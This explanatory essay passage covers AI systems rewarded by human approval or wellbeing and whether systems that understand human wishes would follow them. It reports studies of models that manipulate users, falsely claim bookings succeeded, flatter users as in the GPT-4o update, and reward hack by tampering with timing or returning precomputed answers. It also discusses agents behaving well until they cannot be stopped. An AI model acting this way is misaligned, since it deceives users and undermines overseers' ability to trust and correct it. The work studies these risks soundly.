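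A neutral machine might protect its plan in other ways. Thornley explains that neutral agents can still try to avoid accidents, because only an official shutdown signal ends a trajectory. His rubbish-collecting robot waits for traffic to clear before it crosses a road. By the same reasoning, a happiness machine would let people shut it down but might stop them from breaking its surgical equipment.

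### What the form of a goal can and can't secure

Some protections depend on the form of an agent's preferences. A utility function over end states can't distinguish between people who stayed in control and people who lost it and got it back, and no utility function over all trajectories can reproduce POST.

But a utility function that depends on history can express bad goals as well as good ones. Hibbard's three-argument function takes whole histories as inputs, and it could still give a high rating to having the same dinner every evening. A history-dependent function could even reward only steps that exactly repeat the one before, and a machine that maximised it would freeze people whether or not they enjoyed it.

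A designer can also prevent freezing without a history-dependent score. Suppose the machine in the worked model gets 4 extra points for every step in which people can refuse what it does to them. Ordinary life then scores 10 a step. Bliss still scores 9, because people whose brains the machine has altered can no longer refuse. This utility function is static, and the machine leaves people alone unless it finds a way to keep them in bliss that still counts as letting them refuse.

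## AI systems rewarded by people's wellbeing or approval

Bill Hibbard proposed in 2001 to reward a machine for making people happy, when nobody could build one. Companies now train chatbots partly on whether users like the answers, and some researchers want future agents to learn from measurements of people's health, satisfaction and pain. Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which could not make its targets worth more points, an agent that learns from people may be able to change what they enjoy or approve of. It could then earn more reward without giving them anything they originally wanted.

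### Rewards from the user's life

Human raters usually judge an AI system's advice before anyone has followed it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that this limits what the system can learn, because it can't discover a strategy whose value the rater doesn't recognise. They would instead use "grounded rewards", which measure what happens after the agent acts. A health assistant could earn reward from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results. Users could also report how tasty a cake was or how much their head still hurts. Their list of possible signals includes likes, income and "pleasure/pain".

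They propose adjusting the agent's reward using feedback from the user, rather than permanently fixing one of these signals as the goal. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and output a single reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the combination according to how satisfied the user says they are. If it rewards only steps at first and the user reports being exhausted, it could give steps less weight and sleep more. The agent would still pursue the measured signals, but the network that sets its reward would be adjusted to increase the user's satisfaction.

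This objective changes, like the relearned criterion in Hibbard's 2004 design, but at any given time the network could still rate each day separately. The agents would pursue their goals for months or years, and would accept steps that caused short-term harm if they brought benefits later.

Silver and Sutton think their approach could make AI safer in some ways. An agent could notice that it was distressing people and change its behaviour, and a bad reward could be corrected in response to people's concern before a paperclip maximiser used up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that agents acting on their own for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene, and that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

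### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who proposed scoring plans on human control as well as results, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably use reinforcement learning. But he expects their plan to produce agents that don't care whether people live or die (*“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, 2025). A fitness agent could earn more reward by threatening to kill its user unless they do cardio forever. If its reward depends on steps counted by a wearable tracker, it could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. An AI Spanish tutor rewarded for its student's exam results could bribe the examiner.

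Byrnes also quotes a podcast in which Silver imagined an AI whose overall goal was to support human wellbeing, and which understood people's "distress signals and their happiness signals". Silver added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that the idea needed an enormous amount of research. Byrnes objects that such an AI could score higher by forcing people to give more happiness signals, or by modifying them so that they do. Hibbard admitted to the same error in 2012, and Byrnes says researchers already understood the flaw by 2011.

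If the adjustable network can combine 100 signals, it can produce an enormous number of reward functions, but he thinks every one of them would lead a powerful agent to behave dangerously. He calls this "a 100-dimensional snake pit". Like Hibbard's relearning, user satisfaction is a poor safeguard against frozen pleasure, because people in permanent bliss would presumably report being satisfied.

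Byrnes supports his claim with examples and doesn't prove that every combination of signals fails. He invites Silver and Sutton to write down a reward function so he can show how an agent would exploit it, though he thinks a safe reward function probably exists. He accepts that trial and error works well today. If a boat drives in circles, its programmers can switch it off, change the reward and train it again. He expects this to stop working once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, perhaps by behaving well until nobody can stop it. Silver and Sutton's safety case depends on people noticing problems and correcting them in time, so it would fail then too.

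*Learning from experience* (2026), a blog post by a reinforcement-learning practitioner, defends grounded rewards as the kind of "clear, unbiased signals" that made reinforcement learning powerful in games. A clear signal makes learning easier, but people may not want the agent to maximise what it measures. The score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners was a clear signal, yet an agent trained to maximise it circled to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

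An agent trained on happiness signals might not end up pursuing them, because of goal misgeneralisation. Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they foresee the addiction, even though taking it would be highly rewarding.

Today's chatbots seem fairly kind, and Byrnes thinks this is because they learned from human writing. He doesn't expect agents that learn mainly from experience to acquire the same habits. He adds in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that reward functions for such agents are written in code, not natural language. There is a separate dispute about whether a system that understands people's intentions would act on them.

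### Changing preferences instead of the world

A reward based on satisfaction doesn't specify whose satisfaction counts, or when. In May 2007 a user called DanielLC raised the problem on Felicifia, an online forum about utilitarianism. Preference utilitarians want to satisfy people's preferences, so DanielLC asked whether it wouldn't be much easier to change the preferences than the universe. Muehlhauser and Helm's machine does this by rewiring people to want to lie on the ground.

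Wei Dai's *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem* considers an AI whose utility function adds up how good a history of the world is according to everyone who exists in it. Such an AI might kill everybody alive today and create people who are easier to please. To prevent this, its designers could make it count only the people who exist when it makes a decision, so that new people would add nothing to its score.

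If an AI serves whoever is currently alive, its utility function changes as people are born and die. Suppose everyone alive today wants to preserve the forests, but the AI predicts that people in a century will want to replace them with housing. By its current utility function, replacing the forests would be terrible. Wei Dai concludes that the AI would therefore rewrite itself to serve only the people alive at that moment. Its goal would then stay consistent over time, but the preferences of one arbitrary generation would govern the whole future. Hibbard's 2014 design has this drawback because it keeps today's people as permanent judges.

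One reader objected that the AI would have to be badly programmed to do this, because its current function differs from one that changes with the population. If its designers told it to satisfy whoever is alive at each time, rewriting itself would fail by that standard. This is a fair point, but an AI that judges the future by later people's preferences again has a reason to influence those preferences, as Hibbard's relearning machine did.

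Preferences also change within a single life. Another reader described a former heroin user who had known he was wasting away but hadn't cared as long as he could get more heroin. The reader feared that an AI serving people's changing preferences would lead everyone to wireheading after a few rounds of change. Someone else was less worried about people altering their own preferences, because far more books teach people to resist temptation than to be content with being fat or poor. That is some evidence about which changes people choose for themselves, but an AI might choose different ones for them. *Time in Machine Metaethics* describes an AI that wireheads willing people immediately and offers everyone else a compromise until they feel ready to be wireheaded too.

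### A model in which the AI can change what people want

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which each action leads to a new state with some probability and earns a reward. They add a "cognitive state", θ (theta), which covers a person's preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates events. The AI's actions can change θ, and the same event can earn a different reward under a different θ.

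In one example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes this at first and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further exposure +100. If the AI does nothing, Bob returns to his original state of mind.

Let *x*ₜ be what happens at step *t*, and θₜ Bob's cognitive state at that step. An AI that scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time maximises

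∑ *r*(*x*ₜ, θₜ).

Over *T* steps, showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 + 100(*T* − 1), or 100*T* − 200. This is positive when *T* is at least 3, so the AI then makes him a conspiracy theorist. The example has the same structure as the painful operation in the worked model.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for finite, predictable worlds in which the AI can make one irreversible change to a person's preferences. If its horizon is long enough, the AI will make the change whenever the long-run average reward afterward exceeds the best average available without it. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning are scored in roughly this way, because each click records what the user wants at that moment.

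If the AI instead judges every step by Bob's original preferences, it maximises ∑ *r*(*x*ₜ, θ₀). Showing him conspiracy theories throughout now scores −100*T*, so the AI leaves him alone. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, the AI will keep him that way, and will bring him back if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

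Serving people's original preferences can also make them miserable. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, although he now scores every step at −10. Designs like Hibbard's 2014 one could have the same problem, because present judges might approve of futures that later people couldn't stand.

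A shorter horizon doesn't reliably prevent unwanted influence. An AI that plans only one step ahead wouldn't convert Bob under real-time scoring, but it would choose clickbait, which gets an immediate click and makes the user trust later recommendations less. An AI with a longer horizon would take that loss of trust into account.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which answers differently the question of whose judgement should count:

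| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Favours making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in old preferences, and can make people miserable |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on improving preferences beyond their natural course |
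| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring all later steps | Permits clickbait and rules out long plans |
| Privileged reward | One set the designers consider correct | Requires designers to know which set that is |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

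Carroll and colleagues devised a rule called ParetoUD, which lets an AI follow a plan only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as doing nothing. Among those plans, the AI picks one that can't be made better for one version without being made worse for another. The rule would prevent the operation in the worked model if people who hadn't had it objected to it. But it would also stop an AI from helping someone who, while addicted, preferred the drug to treatment.

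They conclude that each objective either risks undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious to be much use. Their examples are very small, and they assume that the AI knows exactly what people want and how that will change. This assumption strengthens their conclusion, because even perfect knowledge of people's preferences wouldn't determine which ones the AI should serve. All eight objectives apply to whole courses of events, yet some still favour converting Bob.

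### Models trained on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, they collected conversations and trained the model on the especially good and bad ones, then used the updated model in the next round. They used 128,000 different opening situations in 28 settings, divided into four groups.

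In the therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved when the model supported them. The model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence. In the booking conversations, it tried to book a ticket, but the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from travelling. When users were unsure about trying something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, and when they raised political questions, it learned to agree strongly even with extreme views. The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in most of the settings, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

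Most real people wouldn't thank a therapist for encouraging their drug habit, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy test with a group of users in which only 2% would. The model learned to identify those users from clues about their character and encouraged their drug use, but gave everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored about the same as before training.

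The remedies they tried were only partly effective. Adding ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm, although it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also had another model filter out conversations it judged harmful. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

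When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. These justifications may not show how the model chose its answers, because a model's written reasoning can differ from the process that produces its behaviour. But they suggest that an AI's stated concern for people's wellbeing is weak evidence that the AI is serving them.

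The experiment has important limits. Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected manipulation to be rewarded, no real people took part, and the models date from 2024. They found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the result isn't peculiar to one small model. But each conversation lasted only one or two exchanges, and when they tried training over as many as ten steps, it was too unstable to produce significantly more harm. The model learned which answers particular users would reward, but it didn't learn to turn one kind of user into another over months, as the AI does to Bob.

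### The flattering version of GPT-4o

A few months later, something similar happened with real users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that on April 25th OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28th.

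Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had said the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users in comparison trials had liked it.

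OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If 2% of them rewarded harmful answers, as in the therapy experiment, that would be 10 million people. Nobody knows the true share, and OpenAI described a general change in the model's behaviour, not one aimed at vulnerable users.

### Approval is not permanent pleasure

Both cases support the narrower claim that training on approval can teach a system to please people in ways that harm them. The frozen-pleasure argument also requires a system that can keep someone in one condition, and a reward that is highest while they stay there. A thumbs-up doesn't measure pleasure, and the updated GPT-4o could earn approval while reinforcing someone's anger. A person in permanent bliss might never press the thumbs-up button again, so a powerful system that maximised these ratings would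 get more of them by keeping people awake and pressing it. Their lives would be unvarying but not necessarily pleasant.

The reward for Silver and Sutton's health assistant would be better suited to keeping someone in a fixed state than a reward based on ratings, because the assistant could measure the body continuously. But a reward that combined sleep, heart rate and steps might favour the same healthy routine every day rather than bliss. It would favour bliss only if it depended heavily on reported satisfaction or pleasure and the assistant could produce those reports directly.

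In the same first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. One remedy is to reward the system for how people fare over months, as Silver and Sutton propose. This could discourage flattery that users come to regret. But in Carroll and colleagues' model, a longer horizon also gives an AI more time to change people's preferences and gain reward from the change.

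## Whether a system that understands human wishes would still freeze people

In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, the AI knew exactly what Bob wanted and changed him anyway. Many people doubt that a real machine would behave like this, because one clever enough to rewire every human brain would surely know that nobody wanted it to. Bill Hibbard raised a similar objection about smiley faces in 2006, and it applies to every version of the frozen-pleasure argument.

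### Loosemore's nanny

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) takes its title from a remark by the psychologist Gary Marcus that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put us all on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore also quotes Luke Muehlhauser's version, in which the machine rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. He writes that most of us would question the sanity of a person who suggested this, so he finds it odd to call a machine that suggests it superintelligent.

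Loosemore's main argument is that any intelligent machine would know it can be wrong. It would know that its concepts have vague edges, that new information can overturn its beliefs, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it sometimes has to cut a search short. He thinks that if its programmers told it the drip plan came from a design error and conflicted with what they intended, it could go ahead only if it treated its own conclusions as beyond question. He calls this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. The machine would then believe both that it makes mistakes and that it can't have made one here. He expects it to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more account of context, which would make it safe.

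*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply to Loosemore, denies that Yudkowsky assumes any such doctrine. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI understands from its programmers' protests that they now consider its goal a mistake, but it carries on because nothing in its program makes it want what they want. In the discussion of Loosemore's essay, one commenter suggested that the machine would be certain of its goal, not its logic. If the goal is to bring people's brain chemistry as close as possible to some recorded state, the machine might use advice about chemistry, but remarks about true happiness would be irrelevant. Another commenter compared the AI to a machine with faulty arithmetic built in, which never finds the error because it checks its sums with the same faulty arithmetic.

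Both sides can be right, depending on the design. Suppose a machine treats its happiness measure as an estimate of what people want, and is 99% confident in it. The drip is worth 9 if the measure is right and −100 if it is wrong, while ordinary life is worth 6 either way. The drip's expected value is 0.99 × 9 − 0.01 × 100, or about 7.9, so the machine plans to use it. Then everyone protests, and the machine treats such a protest as 20 times as likely if the measure is wrong. The odds that the measure is right fall from 99:1 to 99:20, or 83% confidence. The drip is now worth about −9, so the machine drops the plan, as Loosemore expects.

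If the machine's goal is the measure itself, the drip is still worth 9 despite the protest. The machine can accept without contradiction that its programmers made a mistake in choosing its goal and that it has made none in pursuing it.

### Asking permission first

Programmers could also add "checking code" that compares each plan with what they say they intended. Loosemore (2015) says this would not be difficult in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of his argument. Yudkowsky had called a similar idea extremely good, but warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why the AI would do this without first asking whether it could. He accuses Yudkowsky of assuming that efficiency outranks every other instruction, and says designers could easily rank it much lower.

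Yudkowsky's machine tries to get as much satisfaction as possible, while Loosemore's needs permission before it acts. In the worked model, if the machine loses 1,000 points for operating on people who refuse, it still operates when it has at least 340 steps, up from 7 without the penalty. If it may not operate without permission, it will not operate on people who refuse, however many steps it has. Loosemore is right that such a rule, if it worked as intended, would prevent the drip, and that rewiring the programmers would itself need their permission.

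The machine must still recognise when it needs permission. In the discussion, Loosemore said it would check whether a plan gave people choices or forced something on them, and would consult a sample of people about any plan that used force. A commenter replied that the AI's concept might match this distinction in many examples but differ from it in important cases. For instance, the AI has to count manipulating people with text alone as force.

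Loosemore answered that his proposed machine would see this automatically, because it would decide by satisfying a very large number of weak constraints at once, as he thinks human brains do. Manipulation is connected with deception, deception with harm, and harm with unfriendliness, so the machine would treat them alike. But he kept most of the design private because he believed the same mechanisms would make an AI extremely powerful, so other researchers couldn't check whether it would work. He counted the world's roughly seven billion people as existing minds of this kind, but another commenter objected that some people kill others for getting in their way.

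### Knowing and caring

The best-known short answer to Loosemore's objection is "the genie knows, but doesn't care", from a 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as Yudkowsky's institute was later named. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) quotes the main step of the essay's argument. Programmers might tell a young AI to replace its values with good ones once it is intelligent enough to know what those are. But they have to code this instruction using their own imperfect criteria for good values. The AI may later understand good values far better than they did, but it will use that understanding to pursue whatever their criteria picked out.

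A MIRI research agenda that Barnett also quotes gives an example from biology. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent. They keep their own desires even though they understand the process that produced humans.

Human evolution shows that a mind can understand a purpose without adopting it, but it doesn't show that an AI will do the same. Nobody told humans what natural selection had shaped them to do or corrected them for ignoring it, whereas developers can train a system on how it responds to instructions. Bensinger's argument also assumes that programmers must write the AI's goal before it can understand what they mean. But by 2023, language models could follow fairly subtle requests while still far from superintelligent.

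### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

Barnett argues that people can now ask a model whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. This is more useful than knowledge hidden inside an AI, because an AI can lie about what it knows or keep quiet. Barnett thinks it comes close to solving what MIRI called the value identification problem, which is to find a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. Since MIRI had presented this problem as hard, he thinks its researchers should become more optimistic. He accepts that MIRI never expected AI to have trouble understanding human values, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, cares about them.

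Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, not just its predictions. Barnett answered that he hadn't made the claim Yudkowsky was rejecting.

Barnett accepted one commenter's summary of his view, which was that designers now have a very short way to point to human values because they can write a line of code that queries GPT about what is good. Someone objected that a line of code could also dial a random phone number to get an answer from whoever picked up, and that nobody thinks this would help much with alignment. Others replied that a stranger on the phone would be slow and wouldn't know the context, whereas a language model could be part of the system and evaluate each decision as it was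 made.

GPT-4 would presumably rate a world in which everybody relives the same minute forever as bad. A designer who used it to score futures would therefore avoid the simplest frozen-pleasure outcome. But a model that is reliable in conversation may be unreliable when a powerful machine searches for the futures that model rates highest. Suppose GPT-4 wrongly gives the top score to one future in a million, and only one in a hundred million deserves it. People who asked it about ordinary plans would almost never see a mistake, but about a hundred bad futures would get the top score for every good one.

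### What the earlier texts support

Much of the argument was about what MIRI's researchers had originally claimed. Barnett relies partly on Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), which imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that makes any outcome its user specifies more likely. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't accept instructions in English, so the user sets it to increase the mother's distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

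Yudkowsky concludes that no wish smaller than "an entire human morality" is safe. In a note added in 2024, he says the essay is about how complex human values are and doesn't claim that an AI couldn't understand them. The essay supports him on this, since the device in it isn't an AI and doesn't understand anything. He had already told Hibbard in 2006 that a superintelligence could distinguish a molecular smiley from a human smile.

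Other passages Barnett collected support his own reading. The MIRI agenda calls it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's full intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares discussed the enchanted broom that floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. He called this fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

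The same agenda says that an AI clever enough to work out the intended goals must still be built to pursue them. So MIRI's researchers had described both the problem of specifying what people value and the problem of making a system pursue it. They did present the first as hard, as Barnett says, but Yudkowsky is right that they never thought understanding alone would solve the second. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues also acknowledged that neither of them had expected AI to become so good at language so early.

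The commenters disagreed about why caring should be harder to produce than understanding. One argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. An AI that reasons badly about chemistry will probably make mistakes in other subjects too, and training will correct them, but an AI can be excellent at chemistry without valuing anyone's welfare. Another replied that training can penalise whatever developers choose to score. If half the examples reward good conduct, the system gets as much correction for bad conduct as for false beliefs. The first commenter answered that an AI might behave well only because it had worked out that doing so served some other goal, and training would then not correct it.

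### Models that know they are cheating

We can now observe whether a system that understands an instruction follows it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. In one test, METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The model instead wrote code that found and returned the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated. It also disabled part of the timing mechanism, so the program seemed to run almost infinitely fast.

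METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR contrasts o3 with the CoastRunners agent, which couldn't have known that it was cheating.

Across METR's general set of software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs, although METR may have missed some cases. On a set of AI research tasks, it cheated in over 30% of runs, including every run of one task. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on the research tasks because it could see the whole scoring function or because the tasks were harder. METR also pays people to attempt its tasks, with more money for better scores, and knows of only one person who cheated in the same way.

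For one of the tasks, METR added different instructions and ran the model 20 times with each. It counted how often the model began by describing a plan to cheat. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey published by MIRI, gives the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of runs:

| Instruction added to the task | Runs with a plan to cheat, out of 20 |
|---|---|
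| None | 16 |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 |
| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| Take no shortcuts, because this will help Alzheimer's research | 14 |

With so few runs, differences of two or three could be chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of coding agents, also found explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

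Newer models still do this. According to Rogero, METR found in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks from an early version of one test. In June, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up, so it didn't consider the results a robust measure of what the model could do. In July, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to do better on tests.

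It isn't clear that more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites one benchmark on which they cheated less, and two other studies in which they generally cheated more, except for GPT models in one and Claude models in the other.

These findings refute the general claim that a system that understands an intention will follow it. They don't show that a model would ignore everybody's wishes about their own lives, since a model that cheats on a speed test might still refuse to operate on people. METR also points out that models may treat some of its tasks as games in which unusual solutions are allowed, and on some tasks o3 consistently described its hacks as what the user wanted.

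One way to apply Loosemore's checking code is to have a second model look for cheating and to reduce the first model's reward whenever it is caught. METR warns that this could teach the first model to cheat in ways the second can't detect. It suggests instead using the second model to find weaknesses in the scoring, which developers can then fix.

### Utility functions fitted to a model's choices

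Researchers can also try to infer a system's goals from its choices. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of briefly described outcomes and fitted a utility function to their answers. Larger models' choices were more consistent, so a single function described them better.

A model that consistently preferred more pleasure to everything else in such a test would be a warning sign. But a fitted function summarises the model's answers and needn't be what drives its behaviour. A model could also be very consistent if it had only learned to give the answers a thoughtful person would give. A model that has to choose will pick something even if it has no real preference, and the wording or order of the options may influence its choice. A model's stated preferences may also differ from its behaviour. METR found that models reward hack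 after answering that they never would.

Short descriptions such as "A person is happy today" are a particular problem for the frozen-pleasure argument because they don't specify whether the person had the same day yesterday. To find out whether repetition affects a model's preferences, researchers would have to describe whole lives that differed only in how much they repeated. Even then, the fitted function would cover only the kinds of lives they described.

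### Goals that nobody wrote

Whether a written objective would make a powerful machine freeze people is a separate question from whether current systems get their goals from one. In the worked model, a machine that maximises its happiness score operates on people whether or not it understands their wishes, because those wishes aren't part of the score. A language model doesn't contain such a score to maximise. Its developers choose measures such as user ratings or passing tests, and training strengthens whatever behaviour did well on them. METR notes that o3 gets no reward for a high score in METR's evaluations, so it probably learned to cheat during training and continued to do so in the evaluations.

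The measure doesn't determine what the model learns. Anthropic had found that models which learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Rogero describes how inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, reduced this, although nobody fully understands why and it doesn't always work. Cheating could earn reward with or without the prompt, but the models seem to have learned different lessons from it depending on whether it was forbidden or permitted.

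Many developers aren't trying to give AI a grand goal such as human happiness. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that developers should aim for AI that follows instructions safely, mostly without long-term goals of its own, and that this leaves more room for error. An assistant with no goal for the future of humanity has no reason to freeze people. But METR's results show that training a model to follow instructions doesn't always work either.

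A system can also learn a bad goal when nothing is wrong with the objective its developers wrote, which is called goal misgeneralisation. For example, if everyone who was living well in the training cases also felt pleasure, the system could learn to pursue pleasure. Training can't correct this, because a system that pursued good lives would have earned the same reward. The two systems would behave differently only once they could produce pleasure directly.

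Rogero describes a similar problem with models that researchers trained to detect pneumonia in medical scans. The models partly learned to recognise which scans came from hospitals with more pneumonia, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero calls this reward hacking, but if the training labels were correct, it is closer to misgeneralisation. The models had found a clue that usually went with the right answer, like the weather in the story about the tanks.

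A system that understands human wishes may be easier to train well, because it has a concept of "what these people want" that could become its goal. But it also has a concept of "what the grader rewards", and that goal would fit the training at least as well. Rogero reports an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research fine-tuned o3 to believe certain things about what users, developers and the grader preferred, and tested what it did when those preferences conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader's preferences, and increasingly so as training went on.

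Developers can correct a wrong objective, but if the system has misgeneralised, they need training cases in which the two possible goals conflict. These cases could include people who want to grieve for a friend instead of feeling better, or who turn down a drug they would enjoy. An assistant that pursued only pleasure would then lose reward, unless it had learned to behave well for some other reason. But developers couldn't safely give the assistant a real chance to put everyone into permanent bliss, so they would have to rely on what it had learned from the smaller cases.
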